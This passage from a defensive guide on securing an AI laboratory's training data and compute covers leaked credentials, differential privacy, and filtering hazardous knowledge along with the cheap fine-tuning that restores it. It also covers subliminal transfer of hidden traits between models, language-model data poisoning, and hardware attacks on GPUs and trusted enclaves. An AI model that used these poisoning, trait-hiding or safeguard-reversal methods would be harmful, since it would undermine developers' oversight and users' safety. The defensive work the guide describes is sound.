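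The laboratory can also test its own filters by adding 1,000 harmless documents with known markers to a copy of part of the corpus and counting how many each filter removes. The copy has to stay out of the training set. This test provides the kind of evidence NSA asks for, but it shows only how well the filters catch poison that resembles the test documents.

### Passwords, access keys and personal details

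Web crawls also collect information that people published by mistake. In February 2025, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, reported that Common Crawl's December 2024 snapshot contained nearly 12,000 keys and passwords that still worked, including one key that appeared more than 57,000 times.

A model can repeat parts of its training data. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming questions, then asked each model for questions on particular topics. Without poisoning, the models reproduced between 1.2% and 2.4% of the training questions almost word for word. One hundred poisoned examples, designed to increase this leakage, raised it to 8.44% in one model. With more requests, another poisoned model revealed 19.31%. The experiment leaked questions rather than passwords, but it shows that one contributor's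 data can expose what others supplied.

Software finds credentials by looking for patterns. Many access keys begin with a fixed prefix and have a known length, while others stand out because their characters are unusually random. Personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses also have recognisable formats. A password made of ordinary words has no such format, nor does a sentence that identifies someone as the only dentist in a named village. Learned models can find some of these, but they also raise more false alarms.

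Masking replaces sensitive text with something false but realistic, which keeps the document useful. Software might change "Anna Vogel" to "Clara Weiss" throughout an article and replace her phone number with an unassigned one. NSA recommends keeping the distribution of values the same, so that masked medical records, for instance, still contain a realistic range of ages. For access keys, a plain placeholder is safer because a model doesn't need to learn what a realistic key looks like.

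The engineers should not test a suspected key by using it, since that could mean entering someone else's system without permission. They can instead mask every suspected key and report serious leaks to the companies that issued the keys. Masking leaves the secret in the raw file, so the laboratory has to protect or delete that file in addition to protecting the cleaned copy.

### Differential privacy

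Masking protects only what the software recognises. Differential privacy instead limits how much a trained model can depend on any one document, whatever the document contains. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one document, and let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models:

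Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from δ. The maximum factor is about 7.4 with ε = 2 and almost 3,000 with ε = 8. A small ε makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular document was in the training data.

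Developers usually achieve this by changing how training adjusts the weights. For each batch, the software computes the adjustment that each document would cause and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the adjustments and adds random noise. The limit stops any one document from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

The noise also makes the model less accurate, and NSA warns about the computation that differential privacy requires. In 2016 Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3% without differential privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. The loss seems to be larger for language models. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, from scratch with ε of at most 2. It performed about as well as models from roughly five years earlier that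 were trained without differential privacy.

The guarantee weakens when the same secret appears in many documents. For a group of *k* documents, ε becomes *k* × ε, so the guarantee offers almost no protection for a key that appears 57,000 times. Deduplication therefore has to come first. The same scaling means that a guarantee for single documents doesn't protect against 250 poisoned ones. With ε = 2, the factor for the group would be *e*⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out.

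For pre-training, the laboratory would probably do better to deduplicate and mask its web text than to use differential privacy and accept a large loss of quality. Differential privacy makes more sense for fine-tuning on a small, sensitive dataset, such as medical records, where masking could easily miss private information.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer may want to exclude some accurate, public documents from a model's training data because they could help someone make a biological weapon, even though most readers would use them harmlessly. Excluding them matters most for open-weight models because once the weights are published, anyone can fine-tune the model to undo its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

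O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never read such documents would be harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. They filtered in two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed immediately, as about 92% did in the main phase of training.
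2. A small classifier, trained on examples that included documents labelled by experts, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did, because it processed so few documents. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. At the 8.42% rate, the example laboratory would lose about 11.8 million documents, many of them harmless biology.

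The team tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that could be relevant to weapons but were not themselves dangerous. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard version. The team therefore removed questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone, and ran a second test in which the model could not compare the options. On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

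The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added to other models after training.

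Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave the models passages containing the answers. A safeguard added after training helped prevent this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs some exposure to toxic language to learn to reject it.

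### How hard it is to restore the missing knowledge

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards withstood, but it costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could reverse the Deep Ignorance filtering for less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the harder part, since the research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to build. The protection that filtering gives therefore depends heavily on whether someone else has already collected and published the right material.

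Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. Filtering had more effect on the larger models. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost up to about $80 and took less than 0.5% of the computing used to train it.

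Filtering individual tokens can have a larger effect than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They marked medical tokens and either ignored them when adjusting the weights or replaced them with a blank, which kept the rest of each useful page. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained this way used over 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 30 times. Labelling mistakes made the filtering less effective, but a stricter threshold could compensate for them.

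A developer can also train a model to be worse at predicting the unwanted text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that did this for medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens as for a model trained on filtered data alone. The method also loses some accuracy on the text that the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size.

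All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most used substitutes for dangerous knowledge. They support filtering as a way to make misuse harder, particularly for someone who lacks the documents, but a well-prepared attacker could still restore what the filter removed.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Every filter described so far depends on something in the text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. For example, Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German.

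*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues ran. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats as well. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a smaller open model. They also found that harmful tendencies could pass between models in this way.

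Rewriting text with a language model can introduce a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. When the favourite was dolphins, student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often. The rise was 18.1 points when the original text contradicted the preference. A laboratory that paraphrases web pages to remove poison could therefore pass the paraphrasing model's traits on to the model it trains.

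One possible explanation is that training a student on a teacher's output pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this happens for a single, sufficiently small training step if both models started from the same weights. Evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. The example laboratory starts its model from random weights, which limits its risk. The risk would rise if the laboratory later used its own pre-trained model to write fine-tuning examples and then trained another copy of that model on them.

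Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the responsible data by its effect on the model instead of its content. They estimated how each example changed the weights and compared this with the change that would make the model name a particular animal. In one model, this worked well for a preference for dogs but much less well for elephants. Ranking whole examples gave weak results in a second model and results close to chance for most animals in a third. Choosing individual tokens worked better. All these methods also require the developer to know which trait to look for.

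Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher model and compare the resulting changes to the weights. Each task needs different skills, so the changes that come from learning them vary between datasets, whereas a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same direction every time. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is *S*⁻¹Δ̄. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ reduces the parts of the average change that vary most between datasets.

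Engineers can then exaggerate that direction and see what the model starts talking about. In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the preference and suppressed it with almost no effect on the model's other work. But it always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. Animal preferences are a mild test compared with a hidden harmful tendency.

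The easier precaution for the laboratory is to find out which model wrote any generated text and test that model before using its output. The staffing firm's contract should require writers to say when they used a language model and which one. The security officer can add that information to each example's record and hold back any text from a model the laboratory has not tested.

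## Securing the machines and software provided for training

Hashes and signatures protect the example laboratory's data only until a training machine reads it. Anyone who controls that machine could then change the text in memory, copy the licensed articles or steal the partially trained weights. The two infrastructure engineers therefore secure the machines before loading any data, starting when they choose which machines to buy or rent.

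### Owned, dedicated and shared machines

A laboratory can buy servers, rent whole servers, or rent part of a server shared with other customers. The Atlantic Council explains in *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) that cloud customers specify the work and the provider carries it out. A customer's data therefore passes through hardware and software that the provider controls.

| | Owned | Dedicated, rented | Shared, rented |
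|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hardware | The laboratory | The provider | The provider |
| Who could see the data | The laboratory's administrators | Also the provider's administrators | Also other customers, if the isolation fails |
| Duties that stay with the laboratory | All of them, including guards and disposal | Usually the operating system, training software, network rules, accounts and keys | Usually the training software, accounts and keys |

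RAND publishes separate lists of baseline controls for cloud and on-premises compute. The cloud list covers access roles, multifactor login, storage, firewalls, network separation, monitoring and hardening (removing or switching off whatever the training doesn't need). Only the on-premises list mentions guards, badges, cameras, entry records kept for 90 days, and the destruction of retired hardware. A rented server needs those protections too, but the provider must supply them. The security officer should use the cloud list for the laboratory's own work and turn the on-premises list into questions for the provider.

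If the laboratory owned the hardware, it would not have to trust a provider, but it would have to guard the building. That is hard to justify for eleven staff and a run of less than three days, so the laboratory decides to rent whole servers for both jobs, 16 to clean the data and eight to train the model.

### Isolation between customers

Providers usually separate customers on a shared server with containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the server's other virtual machines.

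In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let code escape from its container. The toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a customer who could run their own container on a shared server could take full control of the server, then steal or alter every other customer's data and models, even if the server wasn't reachable from the internet.

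The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixes it. Operators who cannot upgrade can disable the faulty feature. The flaw's official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), listed no known exploitation in July 2025. But Wiz, which had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, advises providers to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each customer's containers.

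### Memory faults on shared GPUs

Rowhammer attacks can change another customer's data without breaching the software that separates customers. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits this way on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, in a setting where customers take turns on the same chip. They found only eight bits they could flip, but a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

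One bit can do this much damage because some of the bits that store a weight hold an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, the exponent takes five bits, and flipping the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the weights around it.

Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which could repair all eight flips. It slowed models running on the A6000 by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the GPU's memory. A year later, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that error correction was not enough. With error correction turned off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

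The GPUs appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two, but after three flips the hardware can "repair" the wrong bit. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repaired. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each one stopped all work on the GPU until a reset. If every reset took 0.3 hours, the server would be out of use for about 5.5 hours a day. The team also used both kinds of error to take control of the host computer.

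An attacker has to run programs on the GPU to do any of this. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the other models they tried, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, and the earlier tests found none on an A100. These results are reassuring for data-centre hardware, but a different access pattern might still cause flips. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the team's code was due for release on 15 November 2026, so the officer should assume that attackers now have it.

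OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises Nvidia's current advice. Operators should keep error correction on, restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, use data-centre products where security matters most, watch for memory errors and review how customers share GPUs. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. The laboratory should also check what the provider allows before signing a contract, because Lin and colleagues rented three of their four GPU models from a company that gave customers no way to turn on error correction.

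### Separating the training network

Ray is a widely used open-source program that distributes jobs across a cluster. Its job service runs any job it receives without requiring a password, because its developers intended it for closed networks. But many users have left it open to the internet.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two series of attacks on Ray clusters in *ShadowRay 2.0*. In the first, which their company Oligo Security disclosed in March 2024, intruders used thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords and keys, and copy data from running AI jobs. The second may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November 2025. By then, more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed, although some were decoys and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised.

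Ray's developers dispute that this is a flaw, and no version removes it. They advise enforcing security outside the cluster. An intruder who can submit jobs could also alter the dataset or replace a saved model, and even the theft of computing time is expensive. At $3 per GPU-hour, a week's use of the laboratory's 64 GPUs would cost about $32,000, far more than the $12,000 training run.

RAND recommends isolating training environments from other systems. The laboratory's engineers put the data-cleaning servers, training servers and administration tools on three separate networks. The training network has no route to the internet and can reach only the approved storage, the key service and the log store. Staff connect through one gateway machine, which requires multifactor login.

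Blocking outgoing connections matters as much as blocking incoming ones. At one gigabit a second, someone could copy the finished weights out of the cluster in under two minutes. The engineers test the blocks by trying to connect to every server from an outside address, and from every server to an outside address. They repeat both tests whenever someone changes a firewall rule.

### Verified software images

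Each training server starts from an image, a single file containing the operating system, drivers, training framework and smaller packages. An attacker who slipped an altered package into the image could use it to change documents after the final hash check or copy the weights to someone else. RAND warns that poor package management can expose a model to attack, and recommends repositories that vet the packages they distribute.

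The engineers list the exact version and hash of every package, download the packages to a private store and scan them for known flaws. They build the image on a separate machine and sign its hash. Every server then uses the same image. The training network has no internet access, so no program can fetch a newer package during the run.

Software fixed at one version does not receive security updates. If the image contained version 1.17.7 of Nvidia's toolkit, a matching hash would only confirm that all eight servers had the flaw. The engineers therefore check the package list against newly published flaws shortly before training, and rebuild and sign the image again if they find a serious one.

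### Firmware

Firmware is the software that starts a processor, drive or network card before the operating system loads. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system, so a previous customer could leave it behind on a rented server. The usual defence is secure boot, in which each stage of startup checks the digital signature of the next and refuses to start it if the check fails.

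*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs this process for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Code built permanently into the chip checks the first firmware, as does a separate security chip if the server has one. That firmware checks the signature on a second program, which then checks the program that manages the GPU. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so the reconstruction had to draw on patents, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and records of what the driver sent to the GPU.

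A valid signature shows that the manufacturer released the firmware, but the firmware may still be an old version with a known flaw. The engineers ask the provider for the firmware versions on every server and compare them with the manufacturers' security notices. Some components, such as drives, may not report their firmware in a way a customer can verify, so the laboratory has to rely on the provider for these.

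### Measured boot and remote attestation

Measured boot produces a record of what a server started. Before each component runs, the previous one computes its hash and sends it to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

*new value* = hash(*old value*, hash(*component*))

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they started, so changing one byte of a driver changes it. Measured boot does not block anything by itself. In remote attestation, the chip signs the final values and the server sends them to another computer, which decides whether to trust the server.

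### Encrypted storage and key release

The laboratory encrypts its documents before uploading them, so someone who steals a drive from the provider cannot read them. It also encrypts the copies of the model that it saves during training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that these copies let a run recover from a failure but are also portable versions of the model, and that existing standards do not protect them adequately.

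The training servers need the storage key, and a key saved on the same drives would protect nothing. The laboratory keeps it in a key service on its own premises, which releases it in six steps:

1. A training server starts, and its security chip records the hashes of the firmware and image.
2. The key service sends the server a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The server returns a signed report containing the random number, the recorded hashes and a new public key. The matching secret key stays on the server.
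4. The key service traces the signature to the hardware maker's certificate and checks that the maker has not withdrawn it.
5. It compares the hashes with the values that the security officer has approved.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the storage key with the server's public key and sends it. If anything differs, it sends nothing and alerts the officer.

A server with an altered image never receives the decryption key. But once an ordinary server has the key, it holds both the key and the decrypted text in memory, where an administrator at the provider might be able to read them.

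### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment protects data while the server is using it. Intel's version for virtual machines is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the provider's administrators cannot read. RAND recommends this approach, known as confidential computing, for cloud and on-premises machines.

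Training also needs protection on the GPU. Nvidia introduced this protection with the H100, and Gu and colleagues describe how it works. The GPU has to hold the data unencrypted to compute with it, so it blocks the host from reading the memory that holds the data. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.

The GPU provides its own attestation report, signed with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip and on the firmware it has loaded. The virtual machine checks the certificates against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because an altered driver could supply a false one. It then compares the hashes in the report with Nvidia's published values. In the six steps above, the key service would require valid reports from both the main processor and the GPU.

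Gu and colleagues also found some weaknesses. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations through which a host normally controls the GPU. In protected mode, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what most of these are for. The system encrypted the content of commands to the GPU but left most of the accompanying details readable. A hostile host could use these details to follow what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat or reorder commands.

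The protection does not cover several parts of the system. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), customers still have to trust the processor's maker, its firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine, and software has to encrypt anything sent to a disk or network. The laboratory's eight servers exchange weight adjustments throughout training, and this traffic needs its own encryption. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on servers with Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, customers can verify the main processor and the GPUs but not the software that controls the switch connecting the GPUs.

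A trusted execution environment protects everything the customer puts inside it, even a poisoned dataset or a malicious package in an approved image. It does not protect availability, because the provider can still switch the server off.

### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one server with Nvidia B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off. With it on, running a trained language model was about 1–3% slower with a well-chosen configuration and 30–40% slower with standard software settings. The protection did not affect the GPU's arithmetic or usable memory. The slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs and from a fixed delay for each operation the host starts, which matters less with large batches.

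Those percentages may not apply to training, which sends weight adjustments between GPUs after every batch. For the laboratory's 64-hour run, a 3% slowdown would add about two hours and $370, while 40% would add nearly 26 hours and $4,900. The engineers can measure the slowdown before committing themselves by timing 500 batches with and without protection. At about 1.3 seconds a batch, the test takes 11 minutes without protection and somewhat longer with it.

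### Physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each requires an attacker to fit a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets.

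Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had all its security updates, which let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with another computer's report while running work without any protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the attack as taking three minutes.

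Intel says that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so there is no software fix for physical attacks that exploit this encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected server processors, which include the Xeon 6, and repeats Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access and uses only software to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

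The best available defence is to control where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from processors known to be in one. The second option is easy for the laboratory because it has only eight training servers. The provider supplies the identities of their processors, and the key service rejects reports from any others.

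Trusted execution environments protect better against a remote intruder or another customer than against a dishonest provider. The laboratory already rents whole servers, so it will use these environments only if the timing test shows a slowdown below 10%. Otherwise it will rely on measured boot and its contract with the provider. A developer whose weights would attract a foreign intelligence service has a much stronger reason to accept the slowdown, and perhaps to own the building.

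### Logging

Logs should record who logged in, what they changed, which jobs ran, which machines exchanged data and what hardware errors occurred. An intruder who takes over a server will try to erase their traces, so each server should send its log entries immediately to a separate store. RAND recommends backup storage where nobody can change the records.

The engineers need more than one source for important measurements. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the intruders used only about 60% of CPU capacity to avoid attention and hid their GPU use from Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz show a case in which Ray reported no GPU activity while a hidden program was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Comparing Ray's figures with those from the GPU driver or the provider's power readings could have exposed the program.

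The Foundation for American Innovation also warns that training clusters move so much data so fast that monitoring methods that work in office networks may be impractical. The laboratory records the source, destination and size of each transfer instead of inspecting its contents, which is enough to detect 14 gigabytes going to an unexpected destination.

A sudden rise in corrected memory errors can indicate a Rowhammer attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple bit flip can look like an ordinary corrected error. The absence of a sudden rise is therefore weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

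### Wiping and destroying hardware

A retired drive may still hold licensed articles or the finished model weights. For machines the laboratory owns, RAND recommends keeping the hardware in locked storage, recording everyone who handles it, and destroying it. The laboratory can't shred a provider's drives, but it can destroy every copy of the encryption key, which makes the remaining data unreadable. This works only if engineers turned on encryption for all the drives, including the temporary ones inside each server, before writing the first file.

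Drives also fail during a run, and a technician may return a faulty one to its manufacturer. The contract should require the provider to destroy failed drives or prove that they held only encrypted data. GPU memory also needs to be cleared. In Nvidia's protected mode, the GPU can delete its keys and wipe its memory before the host regains access, as Gu and colleagues describe. Without that mode, the engineers should ask how the provider clears GPU memory between customers.

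### A checklist for the rented cluster

The engineers carry out these steps in order, and the security officer keeps the evidence. Where possible, the evidence comes from testing the control by trying to break it.

| Step | What the laboratory does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the servers | Rents whole servers, avoids models with known unfixed attacks where it can, and turns on GPU error correction | Contract, list of models, error-correction status of each GPU |
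| 2. Question the provider | Asks about guards, cameras, staff access, repairs and drive destruction | Written answers and a recent outside audit |
| 3. Separate the networks | Blocks internet access and allows staff in only through the gateway | Failed connection attempts in both directions |
| 4. Build the image | Fixes package versions, scans them and signs the result | Package list, scan results, signed hash |
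| 5. Check the firmware | Compares versions with the makers' security notices | Version list for each server |
| 6. Test key release | Starts one server with a deliberately altered image | Record of the key service refusing it |
| 7. Encrypt the storage | Encrypts shared storage, temporary drives and saved models | A sample file that is unreadable without the key |
| 8. Start the logs | Sends entries to the separate store and tries to delete one | Record of the failed deletion |
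| 9. Load the data | Hashes the dataset again on the cluster | Match with the signed root |
| 10. Return the servers | Copies out the finished model, destroys the keys and clears the GPUs | Key-destruction record and the provider's certificate |

If the provider replaces a server during the run, the engineers repeat steps 1 and 3 to 8 for the new server before it receives any data. They also add the new server's processors to the key service's list and remove the old server's, so that a machine sent away for repair can no longer obtain the key.

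## Restricting access to data and computing resources

A well-secured cluster will still run commands from anyone with a valid login. An employee, a contractor or a thief with a stolen password could copy or alter the example laboratory's data without defeating the machines' protections. The laboratory therefore has to decide who needs access to what, check who is logging in, record what they do, and remove access that nobody needs any more.

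### Classifying the data

NSA recommends sorting data by its sensitivity and the protection it requires. The laboratory's security officer uses four levels:

| Level | Examples | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The published crawl snapshot | All staff |
| Internal | Cleaned crawl text, filter settings | Data engineers and researchers |
| Confidential | Licensed articles, contractor-written examples, saved models | Named staff who need it |
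| Restricted | Lists of leaked passwords, hazardous documents, signing keys | One or two named people for each item |

Processing can make data more sensitive. The crawl is public, but a list of the working passwords that a scanner found in it would save a thief from having to search for them. Documents removed by a filter for hazardous knowledge form a collection of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expected finding suitable documents to be the hardest part of reversing their filter, so the laboratory should delete the rejected documents or restrict access to them.

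These levels cover only who may read the data. Public text needs as much protection against tampering as confidential text, because the model learns from both. The officer therefore sets permission to change data separately from permission to read it. All staff may read the stored snapshot, but nobody may edit it.

NSA also advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. If the laboratory applies this rule to training, weights trained on its confidential licensed articles are also confidential. This is a sensible default because a model can repeat parts of its training text. A laboratory that wants to publish its weights should decide separately whether to lower their classification, after testing the model for copied passages and checking the licence.

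### Separating five rights

"Access to the training data" can refer to several different permissions. Permission to read a dataset allows a person to copy it, and permission to change it allows them to poison it. A person who can approve data decides whether a particular version is fit for training. A person who can start a run can use computing time and choose which data the model sees. A person who can alter a run in progress may be able to change its settings, point it to another folder or replace a saved copy of the model.

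RAND recommends assigning such rights to roles instead of individuals. When someone changes jobs, an administrator then changes one role instead of searching for dozens of separate permissions. The laboratory assigns its rights like this:

| Role | Read data | Change data | Approve data | Start a run | Alter a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Crawl and licensed text | Only through reviewed scripts | No | No | No |
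| Contractor | Own examples | Own examples, until submission | No | No | No |
| Researcher | Approved data | No | No | Small tests; the full run needs approval | With a second person's approval |
| Cluster administrator | No | No | No | No | Pause only |
| Automated curation program | Its input folder | Adds new files, cannot overwrite old ones | No | No | No |
| Security officer | Samples for review | No | Yes | No | Pause only |

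The right to alter a training run is easy to overlook, but someone who can redirect a running job to another folder can poison the model without touching the approved dataset. Souly and colleagues found that partly trained models learned to switch languages after about four batches of entirely poisoned text, which the laboratory's cluster would process in well under a minute.

Anyone who can edit the curation program can use its permissions. A data engineer who is not permitted to alter documents directly could add a line to the program that alters them, and the log would record the alteration as a routine cleaning step. An engineer therefore cannot deploy a new version until a colleague has reviewed it.

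The "No" entries for the cluster administrators (the laboratory's two infrastructure engineers) are enforced partly by rules rather than technical barriers. Encryption keeps them from reading stored files, but not necessarily the decrypted text in a training server's memory. The laboratory therefore gives them full control of a server only for a specific repair. The officer approves each session, the access ends automatically after four hours, and the server sends a record of every command to the separate log store.

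### Combinations that let one person hide a change

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one person holds both. The officer looks for such combinations by asking how the holder of each role could alter a document without anyone else seeing the change.

| Rights held together | What the holder could do | How the laboratory separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Change data and approve it | Add poisoned documents and sign the result | Someone else approves every version |
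| Change data and edit the log | Alter a document and delete the entry | Data engineers cannot write to old log entries |
| Edit a cleaning script and approve it | Hide the change in a routine step | A colleague reviews the script |
| Start a run and choose any folder | Train on data that nobody approved | The training program accepts only a signed dataset |
| Assign roles and hold any other role | Give themselves whatever right is missing | One person requests a role change and another approves it |

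Anyone who can assign roles can bypass all the other separations between roles. An infrastructure engineer with this right could make himself a data engineer and an approver for ten minutes, change the data, approve the change and then remove both roles. The log would record this, but someone would have to read it to find out. The laboratory's software therefore blocks role changes until the officer has approved them, and it alerts the research director to any change in the officer's own rights.

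### Requiring two people to approve a change

The append-only log helps people find an unauthorised change later, whereas two-person approval can stop the change from reaching the training set. The laboratory uses this procedure:

1. A data engineer submits a proposed version of the dataset and signs its hash.
2. Software lists how many documents differ from the last approved version, which script changed them, and a random sample of the differences.
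3. The security officer examines the list and the sample. The research director does this when the officer is away.
4. The approver signs the same hash.
5. The storage service releases the new version for training only if it has valid signatures from two different people.

Both people have to sign the hash, not just a request called "remove duplicate articles", because otherwise the engineer could get approval for a harmless version and then substitute another. Any change after approval restarts the procedure.

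Suppose each person has a 1% chance a year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. If any of the three data engineers could alter and approve data alone, the chance that at least one of them could do harm would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With two-person approval, an attack also requires at least one of the two approvers to be dishonest or compromised, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The chance of both is about 0.06%, which is about 50 times lower than 3%.

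That calculation assumes the failures are independent, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's login system could act as both people. The approvers should therefore keep their signing keys on separate physical devices. If an engineer uses an AI agent to prepare a dataset, approval from another agent under the same engineer's control does not count as a second person's approval.

The procedure also fails if approvers sign requests without reading them. An officer who receives 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the laboratory groups routine changes into one daily version. Even a careful reviewer who checks a small sample may miss 250 altered documents among 140 million. The full list of differences is more useful because software can use it to flag any document with an unexpected change, such as a sentence added by a script that should only remove email addresses.

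### Checking logins and removing old accounts

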